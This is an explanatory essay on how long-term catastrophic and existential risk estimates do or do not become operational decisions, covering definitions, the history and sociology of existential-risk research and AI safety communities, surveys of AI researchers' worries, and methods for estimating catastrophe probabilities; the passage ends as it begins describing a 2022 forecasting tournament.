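# How Estimates of Long-Term Catastrophic Risk Become Operational Decisions

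## What a risk estimate lacks as a guide to action

Existential risk research, a small academic field, studies how humanity might die out or suffer a disaster from which it could never recover. Over roughly the past two decades, researchers in the field have written about nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence, among other dangers, often stating their conclusions as probabilities. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique by two researchers in the field, cites several. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has put it above one in four, and the astronomer Martin Rees has given even odds of collapse or extinction by 2100. Politicians have also begun to take up the subject. In May 2026 the Australian minister Andrew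 Leigh gave a public lecture on it, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

A risk estimate is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, that a given harm occurs within a given time, such as a 10% chance of human extinction this century. If that estimate were correct, an official who believed it would have good reason for alarm but would still not know which operational decision to make. An operational decision is a choice by a named person or body to do, fund, delay, permit or stop something specific, such as refusing a laboratory its licence. Resolving to take extinction seriously is too general to count.

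Even the terms for the harm need careful use. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of a disaster that would ruin or kill a large part of humanity, with or without extinction. Writers disagree about how large that part must be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the evidence, cites one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit, uses a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, which meets the first threshold but not the second.

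The border between catastrophic and existential risk is also unclear. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential failure. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, though his definition of existential catastrophe also includes unrecovered collapse and permanent dystopia. Cremer and Kemp argue that the usual definitions leave open how much loss is drastic and how sure an analyst must be that it is permanent, which makes them unfit for an assessment that a second analyst could replicate.

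### Five missing elements

Even when the outcome is defined as extinction, the official still needs a causal path to the harm, an indicator to monitor, a threshold for unacceptable risk, an action known to change the risk, and a person with the authority and budget to take it. This list is a working scheme for organizing the material, not a standard one, and other divisions are possible.

Without a causal path, nobody can tell who should be responsible for reducing the 10% risk. For artificial intelligence, ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes to catastrophe: people use AI to wage more destructive wars or escalate conflicts by accident, AI speeds up dangerous sciences such as bioengineering faster than governments can adapt, or developers lose control of a system with superhuman planning ability. A defence ministry, a biosafety regulator and an AI regulator would each recognise one of these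 as its responsibility. A causal path also shows where experts disagree. Some climate modellers estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke dims the sun. Others predict less soot, spread less widely, and a milder outcome. An official can commission research on this disagreement because it concerns a physical step in the path.

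Different events may lead to the same catastrophe. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) expresses risk as the product of hazard (the external source of peril), vulnerability (the weakness in human systems that makes people succumb to it) and exposure (the interface where the two meet). The multiplication is schematic, since vulnerability has no agreed unit, but it widens the choice of policy to include measures that an official would miss by looking only for a single event that kills everyone. Food reserves, for example, do nothing to prevent a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, but they would reduce vulnerability to the failed harvests that either might cause.

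A risk estimate also lacks a trigger level, which is an observable value at which an action agreed in advance begins. Astronomers can set trigger levels for an asteroid's size and odds of impact because they can follow it for years. Other paths to catastrophe are harder to monitor. One pandemic scenario in ÓhÉigeartaigh's survey involves an agent with a long incubation period that spreads to most of humanity before anyone falls ill. Hospital admissions, the obvious measure, would rise only after the chance to contain it had gone. Officials would need a different signal, perhaps genetic material in waste water, and would have to start collecting it before any sign of trouble.

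The official also needs an acceptance limit, the highest estimated risk that a rule allows or an organisation will tolerate. A 10% risk may look intolerable to everyone, but people must still decide whether 1% is acceptable and how much present benefit they should give up to reach it. Measurement cannot resolve disagreements about what counts as a risk. Cremer and Kemp observe that a transhumanist, who hopes that technology will carry humans beyond their biological limits, will regard slower technological progress as a risk in itself, while someone else will regard faster progress as the danger.

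The size of a risk does not determine the remedy. Ord considers AI the largest contributor to existential risk in the next hundred years and recommends research into making advanced AI safe. Cremer and Kemp ask why, given such a high estimate, he does not recommend delaying or stopping development. Some measures also reduce one risk while increasing another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, AI-assisted surveillance could help catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also serve a totalitarian regime or unsettle deterrence by exposing nuclear forces that were previously safe from attack. Liu and colleagues also worry that a government may seize on a simple technical fix as "symbolic action" and leave the harder work undone.

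Finally, someone must be able to act on the estimate. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with 16 people who work on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. One, a specialist in health security, said that when a health ministry asks a treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury wants to know what the word means and what return the spending will bring, and there is no standard definition to offer. A leading AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation "in very general terms". Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common these experiences are, but they show how the problem appears to a budget holder.

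The same study describes a success, in which someone who works to influence legislators persuaded a senior aide to a member of the US Congress that parts of the subject deserved more attention, and helped the aide change a few words in a directive. A significant sum then went to ethics research. The success depended on access to a document that influenced funding. In Nathan and Hyams's account, no probability is mentioned, and the member neither understood nor cared much about the issue.

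Governments can also assign the responsibility formally. In the United States, a 2022 law gave the Secretary of Homeland Security duties concerning global catastrophic risk (RAND, 2024). Boyd and Wilson (2021) judged that New Zealand's work on risk reduction had not properly addressed such threats. They proposed a central, nonpartisan body that would look ahead, coordinate other agencies and answer publicly for its work.

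### Why ordinary risk analysis struggles

Road safety officials have most of what they need to act on a risk estimate. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman repeats a figure of one American in 9,395 dying in a crash each year, and notes that any driver can list precautions, such as wearing a seat belt, slowing down and staying off the roads when drunk drivers are out. Flood engineers have decades of river-level records and learn from levee failures. In both fields, analysts count past cases, estimate a frequency, change something and count again.

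There are no past cases of human extinction from which to estimate its frequency. Even when the threshold is lowered to the death of a tenth of humanity, Sandman finds only two qualifying events in history, both pandemics. Future evidence will not help much either, because nobody would be left to revise the estimate after an extinction, and survival would barely distinguish a high estimate from a low one. If the chance of extinction this century is 10%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the century; if it is 1%, the chance of survival is 99%. A hundred years of survival would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

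The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener builds an argument on this missing feedback. Societies can learn from experience to restrain a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each gains from taking more. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, describes a different problem with rare catastrophes. People judge danger by the examples they can recall, and here they recall none. Their concern does not grow in step with the number of potential victims, and the threat of punishment deters weakly when the disaster might destroy the courts. A summary of the same title from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) presents Wiener as arguing that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty, which many advocates cite. People can learn to manage an uncertain harm by trial and error if it is repeatable,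 but safeguards against an unrepeatable one must be in place before it happens.

Time and geography weaken the incentives further. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a former Oxford research centre, stressed that small yearly probabilities accumulate. If the yearly chance is p and stays constant, the chance over a century is 1 − (1 − p)^100, so a yearly risk of 0.1% becomes about 9.5%, close to the 10% in the example. Over a four-year term of office, the same risk is about 0.4%, so a minister who ignored it would have a 99.6% chance of seeing no catastrophe while in office. The institute also called disaster reduction a global public good. A country that pays for it bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each country tends to spend too little. People not yet born, who would lose most from extinction, cannot vote.

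A government's decision also depends on what others do. The director of a non-governmental organisation told Nathan and Hyams that strict rules in one place might send businesses to another. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) gives a formal reason why expert warnings may not solve this problem. In its model, many separate actors contribute to a common harm, and an expert who cares about everyone's welfare advises them on how bad the damage will be. The actors cannot check the advice, and because each weighs mainly its own losses, they can see why the expert might exaggerate to make them hold back. With enough actors, the model has no equilibrium in which the warning conveys any information, so everyone acts on prior belief even if the expert is honest. This result depends on the advice being unverifiable, which suggests that evidence officials can inspect may influence decisions more than a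 stronger warning.

### How a claim changes as it travels

Sociologists of knowledge study how groups come to accept claims as facts. They temporarily set aside whether a claim is true and ask who makes it credible, by what practices, and what happens to it as it passes between groups. A community's epistemic culture is the set of shared practices by which it decides what counts as knowledge. A philosopher may accept a careful thought experiment as grounds for concern, while an engineer wants a test result and a treasury official wants a costed proposal. The mix of people making claims about extinction has also changed. Beard and Torres (2024) trace the field from transhumanist beginnings, through an ethics centred on the far future, to exchanges with disaster studies and public policy.

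Tutton and Chubb, who convened a 2024 conference panel on the subject, asked who has the power to tell the story of catastrophe, and whose everyday dangers it leaves out when elite institutes speak for humanity as a whole. This matters for decisions because attention and money tend to follow the accepted story. In *From distant catastrophe to present action*, a proposal for a 2026 panel, Bland, Sundaram and Avin argue that present action is hard to justify when threats feel abstract and far away, even though people can act only now, inside particular institutions.

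The meaning of a risk figure can change as it is repeated. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, used a figure of 0.1% a year for the chance of human extinction. According to Sandman, this was a modelling assumption in a discussion of how far to count effects on future generations, and the review never offered it as an empirical estimate. A decade later, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) said the review had "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. A full-page pull-quote in the report called the number an "estimate" and said that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a road accident. *The Atlantic* built an article around that comparison in April 2016.

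In *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, HughPickens.com then credited the estimate to the Global Challenges Foundation, tied it to climate change or accidental nuclear war, and extended it to 9.5% over a century. These changes turned a modeller's assumption into nearly the same claim that the imagined official began with.

After a critic on Tumblr traced the error, the report's authors acknowledged it and had *The Atlantic* correct its text. The correction misstated the number as .01, which was ten times too high. Sandman defends the report's broader point that people insure themselves against small risks and might reasonably do the same against catastrophe. That point doesn't depend on the number, but a decision rule based on the number would, so an official needs to know what a figure was originally for.

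### Two meanings of "gap"

People who complain of a gap between knowledge and action in this area may mean either of two failures. In the first, a claim never affects a decision. Researchers publish an estimate and ministers perhaps quote it, but no one with a budget does anything different. Boyd and Wilson make this complaint about New Zealand, and Nathan and Hyams note that senior officials accept the science of climate change and still do not act decisively. An investigator would look for what is missing, such as a known remedy or someone responsible for acting.

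A decision rule may also exist on paper without anyone following it. A company may publish a trigger level, name the executive who must respond, and then carry on as before when the trigger is reached. Sociologists call this gap between formal policy and daily conduct decoupling. A better probability estimate or a clearer causal path would not fix this, because the organisation already has instructions that it isn't following. An investigator has to compare the policy with what people did when the rule applied, which requires records that organisations seldom volunteer.

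## How existential-risk communities produce and spread their claims

By the time an official hears a risk estimate, the people behind it have settled among themselves which arguments count, whose judgement to trust and which dangers deserve attention. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularised the term "epistemic culture" for such shared practices in 1999, with a comparison of particle physics and molecular biology. Physicists in very large collaborations put much of their effort into understanding the errors of their own detectors, while biologists whose procedure failed were more inclined to vary it and try again. Both groups did good science, by different routes. Collaboration between such cultures takes extra effort, which Kruse and Silvast, in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, discuss under the name "alignment work". (The phrase has nothing to do with aligning AI.)

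Nobody can experiment on human extinction, so researchers who study it have had unusual latitude in deciding what counts as evidence. Over two decades, they have proposed several different standards.

### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, sort the field's history up to 2020 into three waves. Many scholars have worked in more than one wave, and the later waves did not replace the earlier ones, so the waves are not rival camps. Beard and Torres both belong to the field, and Torres has attacked longtermism in print, so their history is partly an argument about where the field should go next.

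The founders inherited a method from scientists who, after 1945, had warned the public about the dangers of research. These scientists traced the steps that could lead to a catastrophe, which helps people look for a step they can interrupt. Carl Sagan and others, for example, traced the steps from nuclear war to famine. Sagan also set a precedent for spreading a claim by publishing popular accounts, including a cover story in *Parade* in October 1983, before the technical study appeared in *Science*.

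Nick Bostrom started the transhumanist wave with a 2002 paper that grouped separate dangers together as existential risks. He combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so creating more happy people counts as a gain. On these assumptions, the worst thing about a catastrophe is the loss of an enormous future. Researchers in this wave accepted reasoning from causal chains and also anthropic reasoning, in which people draw conclusions from their own place in time.

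The best-known example is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length. It assumes that a person is equally likely to be any of the N humans who will ever live, so the chance of occupying one particular place in the birth order is 1/N. That chance is 500 times greater if 200 billion humans will ever live than if 100 trillion will. Between 60 and 100 billion have lived so far, which is consistent with either total. Someone who initially thought the two totals equally likely should therefore favor the smaller one by 500 to 1, which implies an earlier end for humanity. The argument uses no evidence about specific threats such as viruses or warheads, and depends instead on whether people may treat themselves as random draws from everyone who will ever live. According to Beard and Torres, the field widely accepted such reasoning, while outsiders generally did not.

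Transhumanists favoured developing powerful technologies and learning to control them, because the future they hoped for depended on these technologies. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in 2000 for giving up lines of research he considered too dangerous. Bostrom's rule for altruists was to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster, which gave low priority to wars and famines that left humanity's long-run prospects intact.

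The longtermist wave grew after 2009 out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Longtermists hold that most of what matters morally lies in the far future, because most people who will ever live may live then. They brought the Bayesian view of probability as a degree of belief, which lets a person assign a probability to any outcome, however little is known about it, and revise it as evidence arrives. Longtermists accepted expert surveys, simple models and a single author's best guess as evidence, so the lack of past human extinctions no longer prevented anyone from stating a probability.

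Effective altruists chose among causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each one was. Beard and Torres stress that many of them prioritised the control of advanced AI because they judged that extra effort would achieve more there than in nuclear security or climate policy, not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely route to catastrophe. Effective altruists also favoured work on engineered pandemics, and they founded and funded research centres.

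The ranking rested on expected value, the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability. In an often-repeated passage, Bostrom supposes that the future could hold 10^54 years of conscious life and gives that figure a 1% chance of being right. He then values a cut in existential risk of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point at 10^20 lives. The multiplication gives 10^32 years, or about 10^30 lives of a century each, which is ten billion times more. The argument reaches the same conclusion with either figure, so it gives a grant-maker very little to check. Effective altruists have discussed a related worry, which they call Pascal's mugging, that a stranger could extract anything from a person who strictly maximises expected value by promising or threatening something vast enough.

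Researchers from the earth sciences, disaster studies and public policy shaped the third wave, in which catastrophe develops from interacting systems. The lawyer and researcher Karin Kuhlemann contrasts "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly and fit into one discipline, with "unsexy" ones such as soil loss and freshwater scarcity, which build up slowly and belong to no single university department. For any scenario, Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge ask which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or contain it. The evidence comes from environmental science, histories of collapsed societies and specialists who seldom publish in the same journals. Researchers in this wave favour actions such as early detection, faster emergency response and more varied food supplies and settlements.

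Researchers in this wave give up some precision. In 2014 Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh proposed a way to think about the probability that environmental change will push humanity past a point of irreversible loss. Beard and Torres consider the idea important but still underdeveloped. An official who adopts this approach can identify more places to intervene, but no longer has a single number for ranking them.

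### How the ideas reach companies, courts and governments

The longtermist wave's ideas about AI have spread furthest. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three co-authors, examines how they spread. The paper uses qualitative methods to trace the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas, then analyses four sites where people develop those ideas and pass them on. A summary from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, lists the sites as web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

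The groups within existential-risk communities support one another. Career advisers and forum users bring in newcomers and point them towards certain problems. Forecasters supply dates that make the problems urgent. Researchers turn the worry into technical questions, and competition organisers pay people to work on them. A newcomer can learn the arguments, find a job and publish a first paper without leaving the network.

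Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the route with an imagined computer-science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, debates on the forums and takes a job building language models, without ever lobbying anyone. They argue that influence comes mainly from where members work, because members bring the community's questions and assumptions into companies, universities and policy organisations. In UCLA DataX's later *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes a further route through the press. Ahmed points to philanthropies that place journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of influential figures in AI come from AI safety.

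The study deliberately leaves out parallel communities, so it shows how the AI safety community holds together but not whether it is more closed than, say, academic economics. University departments also recruit students, recommend readings and place graduates in government. And a shared culture does not make the claims that circulate within it false.

Interviews show more of the reasoning behind particular choices. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on 46 interviews with effective altruists, transhumanists and existential-risk researchers, and on 15 more about AI safety. One graduate student at first found the arguments for AI safety hard to reconcile with what they knew of machine learning, but population ethics, the study of how to value people who do not yet exist, changed their mind.

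Taillandier and colleagues also trace how one funder changed his mind. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Karnofsky knew little about AI and noted that few people better placed to judge endorsed the institute's mission. By 2015 the foundation Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to lead, had reversed that judgement and made AI risk a priority. Karnofsky explained that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom or the institute's own staff. Once Karnofsky believed that there were no qualified outsiders, the lack of outside endorsement no longer counted against the institute.

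Career routes have become more formal since then. The website 80,000 Hours advises readers on "high-impact" careers, and students at Stanford, Cambridge, Harvard and MIT run existential-risk initiatives with reading groups and summer fellowships. Think tanks provide a way into government. Cremer and Kemp name the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which has passed advice from prominent existential-risk scholars to the British government, and note that Boris Johnson, when he was prime minister, referred to Ord.

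*Existential Advocacy* studies the movement's lawyers. Bliss, a law professor, interviewed 53 people and carried out an ethnography inside the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation that studies how law could protect future generations. Lawyers who pursue social change usually speak for an existing group of people with a grievance, but the lawyers in this movement start by comparing problems, then choose both a goal and a legal strategy through formal procedures meant to limit cognitive bias. Bliss calls this the "priorities methodology". The culture around it values openness about uncertainty, deliberation and what Bliss calls "supportive dissent".

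The method makes lawyers hard to hold accountable, because a client who does not yet exist cannot correct them. One interviewee said of future generations, "They don't get to chime in because: no time travel". The method also makes persuasion harder. Another interviewee reported that lawmakers ask how they can think about extinction with so many "crocodiles closer to the boat". Bliss expects tension as the movement tries to recruit lawyers and others who have not been through its process of ranking causes.

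According to Bliss, these advocates have advised national governments and international organisations and have consulted with lawyers preparing cases. Bliss withholds the details of most projects to protect confidentiality, so nobody else can trace a particular law to a particular adviser. The field's vocabulary has nonetheless reached a statute, the 2022 American law on global catastrophic risk, which defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, finds weaker evidence of influence in a US Senate group's plan for AI policy, which drew headlines for promoting innovation but included a section on safeguards. Senators worried about fraud or privacy could equally have been the source of such a section.

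### Objections and replies

Some of the most detailed criticism of existential-risk research has come from its own researchers. When Cremer and Kemp wrote their critique in 2021, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's CSER, two of the field's main centres. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, a mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism that they find in the field's most widely read works. Few people share these views. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism, and 90% of the 760 respondents to a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they argue that a small group, concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and funded largely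 by the very rich, should not decide which risks everyone else must run.

Defenders reply that preventing extinction needs no special philosophy. Beard and Torres note that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing extinction, and one advocate Bliss interviewed called the movement perhaps the most inclusive of all, "because it's trying to preserve everything". Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then decide what its potential is during a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp answer that people cannot identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. The defence seems sound for measures that only prevent extinction, such as deflecting an asteroid, but it fails when a measure favours one vision of a good society over another.

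Claims about existential risk can lead to harmful responses. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers whether ubiquitous surveillance and policing might be needed if some future technology let a few people destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp object to reading this as a thought experiment, because Bostrom published it in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk. They warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. They also say that researchers in the field are more willing to support bans in biology than in AI. That criticism is now dated, because by the time Transformer published *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the campaign group PauseAI had a US branch and its founder had spoken at a protest called Stop the AI Race.

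Many effective altruists concede that their methods have weaknesses. One told Taillandier and colleagues that expected values calculated over the very long term are "kind of like magic numbers", and another said that colleagues now put wider error bars around their figures. Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the scientific study of catastrophe from the ethics of the far future, borrowing methods from established risk assessment, and letting the public deliberate on which risks to accept.

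In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a written code of eight research principles with a scoring scheme. Navaie argues for the code because safety researchers must show that a system will not do something even under pressure, which is harder than showing that it can perform a task. The code would require researchers to document their claims so that others could check them, but it would not certify any system as safe.

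Navaie also coded ten alignment papers as a pilot. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. With only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone, and authors can rarely cite a replication of a result they are publishing for the first time. The pilot is better evidence that the field discusses its uncertainty than that it avoids checks other fields do.

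In *Existential Risk, Creativity and Well-Adapted Science* (2019), the philosopher Adrian Currie argues that the study of extreme risks needs creative research, which goes far beyond established results, but that the incentives of contemporary science discourage it. A young scientist who spends five years showing that an odd scenario is impossible has done useful work but may have little to show a hiring committee. Currie wants science to be "well-adapted", meaning that its incentives suit its subject.

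The community's forums, prizes and private grants let people pursue ideas that a university department might turn away, but they reward some kinds of originality more than others. According to the forum post *AI safety undervalues founders*, the community values "lone genius" technical work above building organisations, and 80,000 Hours gives researchers most of the attention. Currie's remedy of freer exploration conflicts with Navaie's view that reviewers should treat every safety claim as though it were false. Researchers could satisfy both by considering strange scenarios freely and demanding strict proof only when someone wants to base a decision on one. This is compatible with Navaie's own principle that more severe possible failures require more evidence.

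Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem and, in leaving academia's problems behind, may have lost some of its strengths. Two recent studies give the charge of insularity some support. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps the links among more than 6,000 papers in AI safety and in AI ethics, a neighbouring field that focuses on present harms such as bias. It found that researchers mostly stayed within their own field and that the connections between the two were fragile. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which examines the views of researchers in both fields, reports that technical researchers were more likely to undervalue methods such as interviews and behavioural experiments, and that they collaborated across disciplines less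 often.

The first of these findings, the separation in the network, describes the ethics researchers as much as the safety researchers. The paper reporting it recommends shared research programmes and publication venues. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would remove the boundary by counting any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. A reader replying on Transformer accepted the diagnosis and added that researchers who do address the public offer raw technical papers and abstract calculations about billions of future lives, with few human stories.

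*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more division on important questions than an outsider might infer. It asked them all the same broad questions, as well as what mistakes the community had made, and encouraged them to reason from their own picture of the world rather than defer to colleagues. Taillandier and colleagues heard of a related split within effective altruism, between leaders who had turned towards existential risk and members who still cared most about global poverty. One researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute hoped that the change was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

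### What other AI researchers worry about

If the community's members carry their priorities into companies and government, it matters whether other AI specialists share them. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed the wider profession on this question and first reported the results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had published papers in AI and related subjects, including social scientists and people who apply AI in other sciences. About 7.6% began the survey, and the final analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

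The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, gives the full list in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The table shows the four most common worries and the five that come closest to the existential-risk community's concerns.

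| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the 3% who named existential risk and call this figure a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on speculative dangers. A generous count of answers that reflect the community's concerns would include all of the bottom five rows and come to at most 12%, since some answers may count in more than one row. "Malicious use" is also hard to classify because it could cover anything from online fraud to an engineered pandemic, and Karanam observes that few respondents said what misuse they had in mind. Even so, most answers concerned what people and companies do with AI, while the community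 concentrates on losing control of it.

An open question shows, in respondents' own words, which worries come to mind without a prompt, but not how many people hold each worry, because each respondent names only one. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% of researchers chose misinformation when the same survey gave them a list of harms to tick. Fewer than 9% had named it in the open question. The share of researchers choosing existential risk from a list might be similarly higher, or no higher at all.

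The open question also doesn't measure how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is. TIME's *Katja Grace* describes a survey in which the research organisation AI Impacts asked more than 2,700 AI researchers for probabilities. According to Bliss, around half of them gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such surveys treat researchers as though they could see the future, and hide their uncertainty. The two results are compatible, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name job losses as the chief worry if those seem nearly certain. A minister who read the 3% as the profession's estimate of the danger would be mistaken, since people answering the open question weren't asked to estimate it. Their answers also date from mid-2024, and AI has advanced so far since then that the same people might now rank their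 worries differently.

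## Where probabilities of catastrophe come from and how far they can be trusted

Researchers can't estimate the probability of human extinction by counting past cases, so they rely on other sources, such as records of smaller disasters, models of causes, or people's opinions. SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed 67 such estimates, covering 13 kinds of hazard, in a chapter of Beard and Hobson (2024), *An Anthology of Global Risk*. They rated each method on how well it uses the scarce evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful its results are for policy. The ratings are informal, and the table gives the main ones.

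| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past events and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Expert surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
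| Structured expert panels | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The most rigorous methods are the hardest to apply. About 45% of the sources in the review, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or a formal argument.

### Counting past events

The simplest method assumes that a hazard will strike as often in the future as it did in the past. Researchers have estimated the yearly chance of asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions this way. The method needs a long record. If an event has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, an analyst with a hundred years of data has about a 67% chance (0.996^100) of finding no examples. The risk modeller Gordon Woo recommends studying near misses as well, such as asteroids that passed close to Earth.

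When the record contains only small events, analysts can assume a mathematical relationship between size and frequency and extend it to larger ones, as they have for deaths from biological attacks and for solar storms. The result depends on the relationship they assume. One analyst compared their own estimate of the probability of a repeat of the great solar storm of 1859 with another estimate, and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

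The historical record is also biased, because a disaster that wiped out humanity's ancestors would have left nobody to count it. Risks change over time, too. Air travel, crowded cities and factory farms may make pandemics more dangerous than history suggests, while stricter laboratory safety may make some accidents rarer.

### Modelling the causes

Analysts can also break an unprecedented disaster into steps that have happened before and multiply their probabilities. Two sets of researchers did this for experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous to study them. Both assumed that a pandemic would require a laboratory worker to catch the virus and biosecurity measures to fail. Beard, Rowe and Fox report that the two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, although both came from the same model, because the researchers interpreted the historical evidence differently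 and so multiplied different probabilities.

A fault tree, which engineers developed to study system failures, arranges such steps in a diagram. The analyst starts with the final failure and works backwards. If two things must both go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities; if either is enough, the analyst adds them, provided both are small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accidental nuclear launch requires a false alarm, which has a 10% chance of occurring in a given year, and that officers have a 1% chance of failing to recognise it as false. The yearly risk is then 0.1%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but a political crisis might make false alarms more frequent and officers more likely to believe them.

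A Bayesian network handles such links by giving each event a separate probability for each combination of the events that affect it. Analysts can update the whole network when they learn something new, but they have to supply many more probabilities, and where evidence is thin the result depends heavily on their starting assumptions. Either diagram may help an official even if the final probability is unreliable, because it shows which step a new safeguard would interrupt.

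Some researchers adapt existing large models, such as those for climate or epidemics. Few small teams have the skill to do this well. The original builders also seldom had catastrophe in mind, so an extreme result may be a real warning or a sign that the model has failed.

### Asking experts

Averaging many opinions improves accuracy when people make independent errors that cancel out. It works less well when they share a bias, which is likely among specialists who read the same papers and fill in a survey at the same conference. Survey averages can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives a 25% chance of extinction. Multiplying each expert's own numbers gives 9%,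 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

Structured panels try to improve experts' opinions before combining them. In the Delphi technique, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and then revise their answers. Careful questioning can also help. When David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. He then asked what properties such a disease would need, and all but one accepted that it was possible. The one who still disagreed now gave a reason, which was that public health services would always stop the disease in time.

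Prediction markets reward accuracy with money, but a trader who bet correctly on extinction could not collect the winnings. The forecasting site Metaculus therefore asks people who trade on that question to do so in good faith.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Beard, Rowe and Fox first published their review in 2020 and called for wider use of structured panels. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a very large one. That March, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), some of whom helped organise the panel, had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

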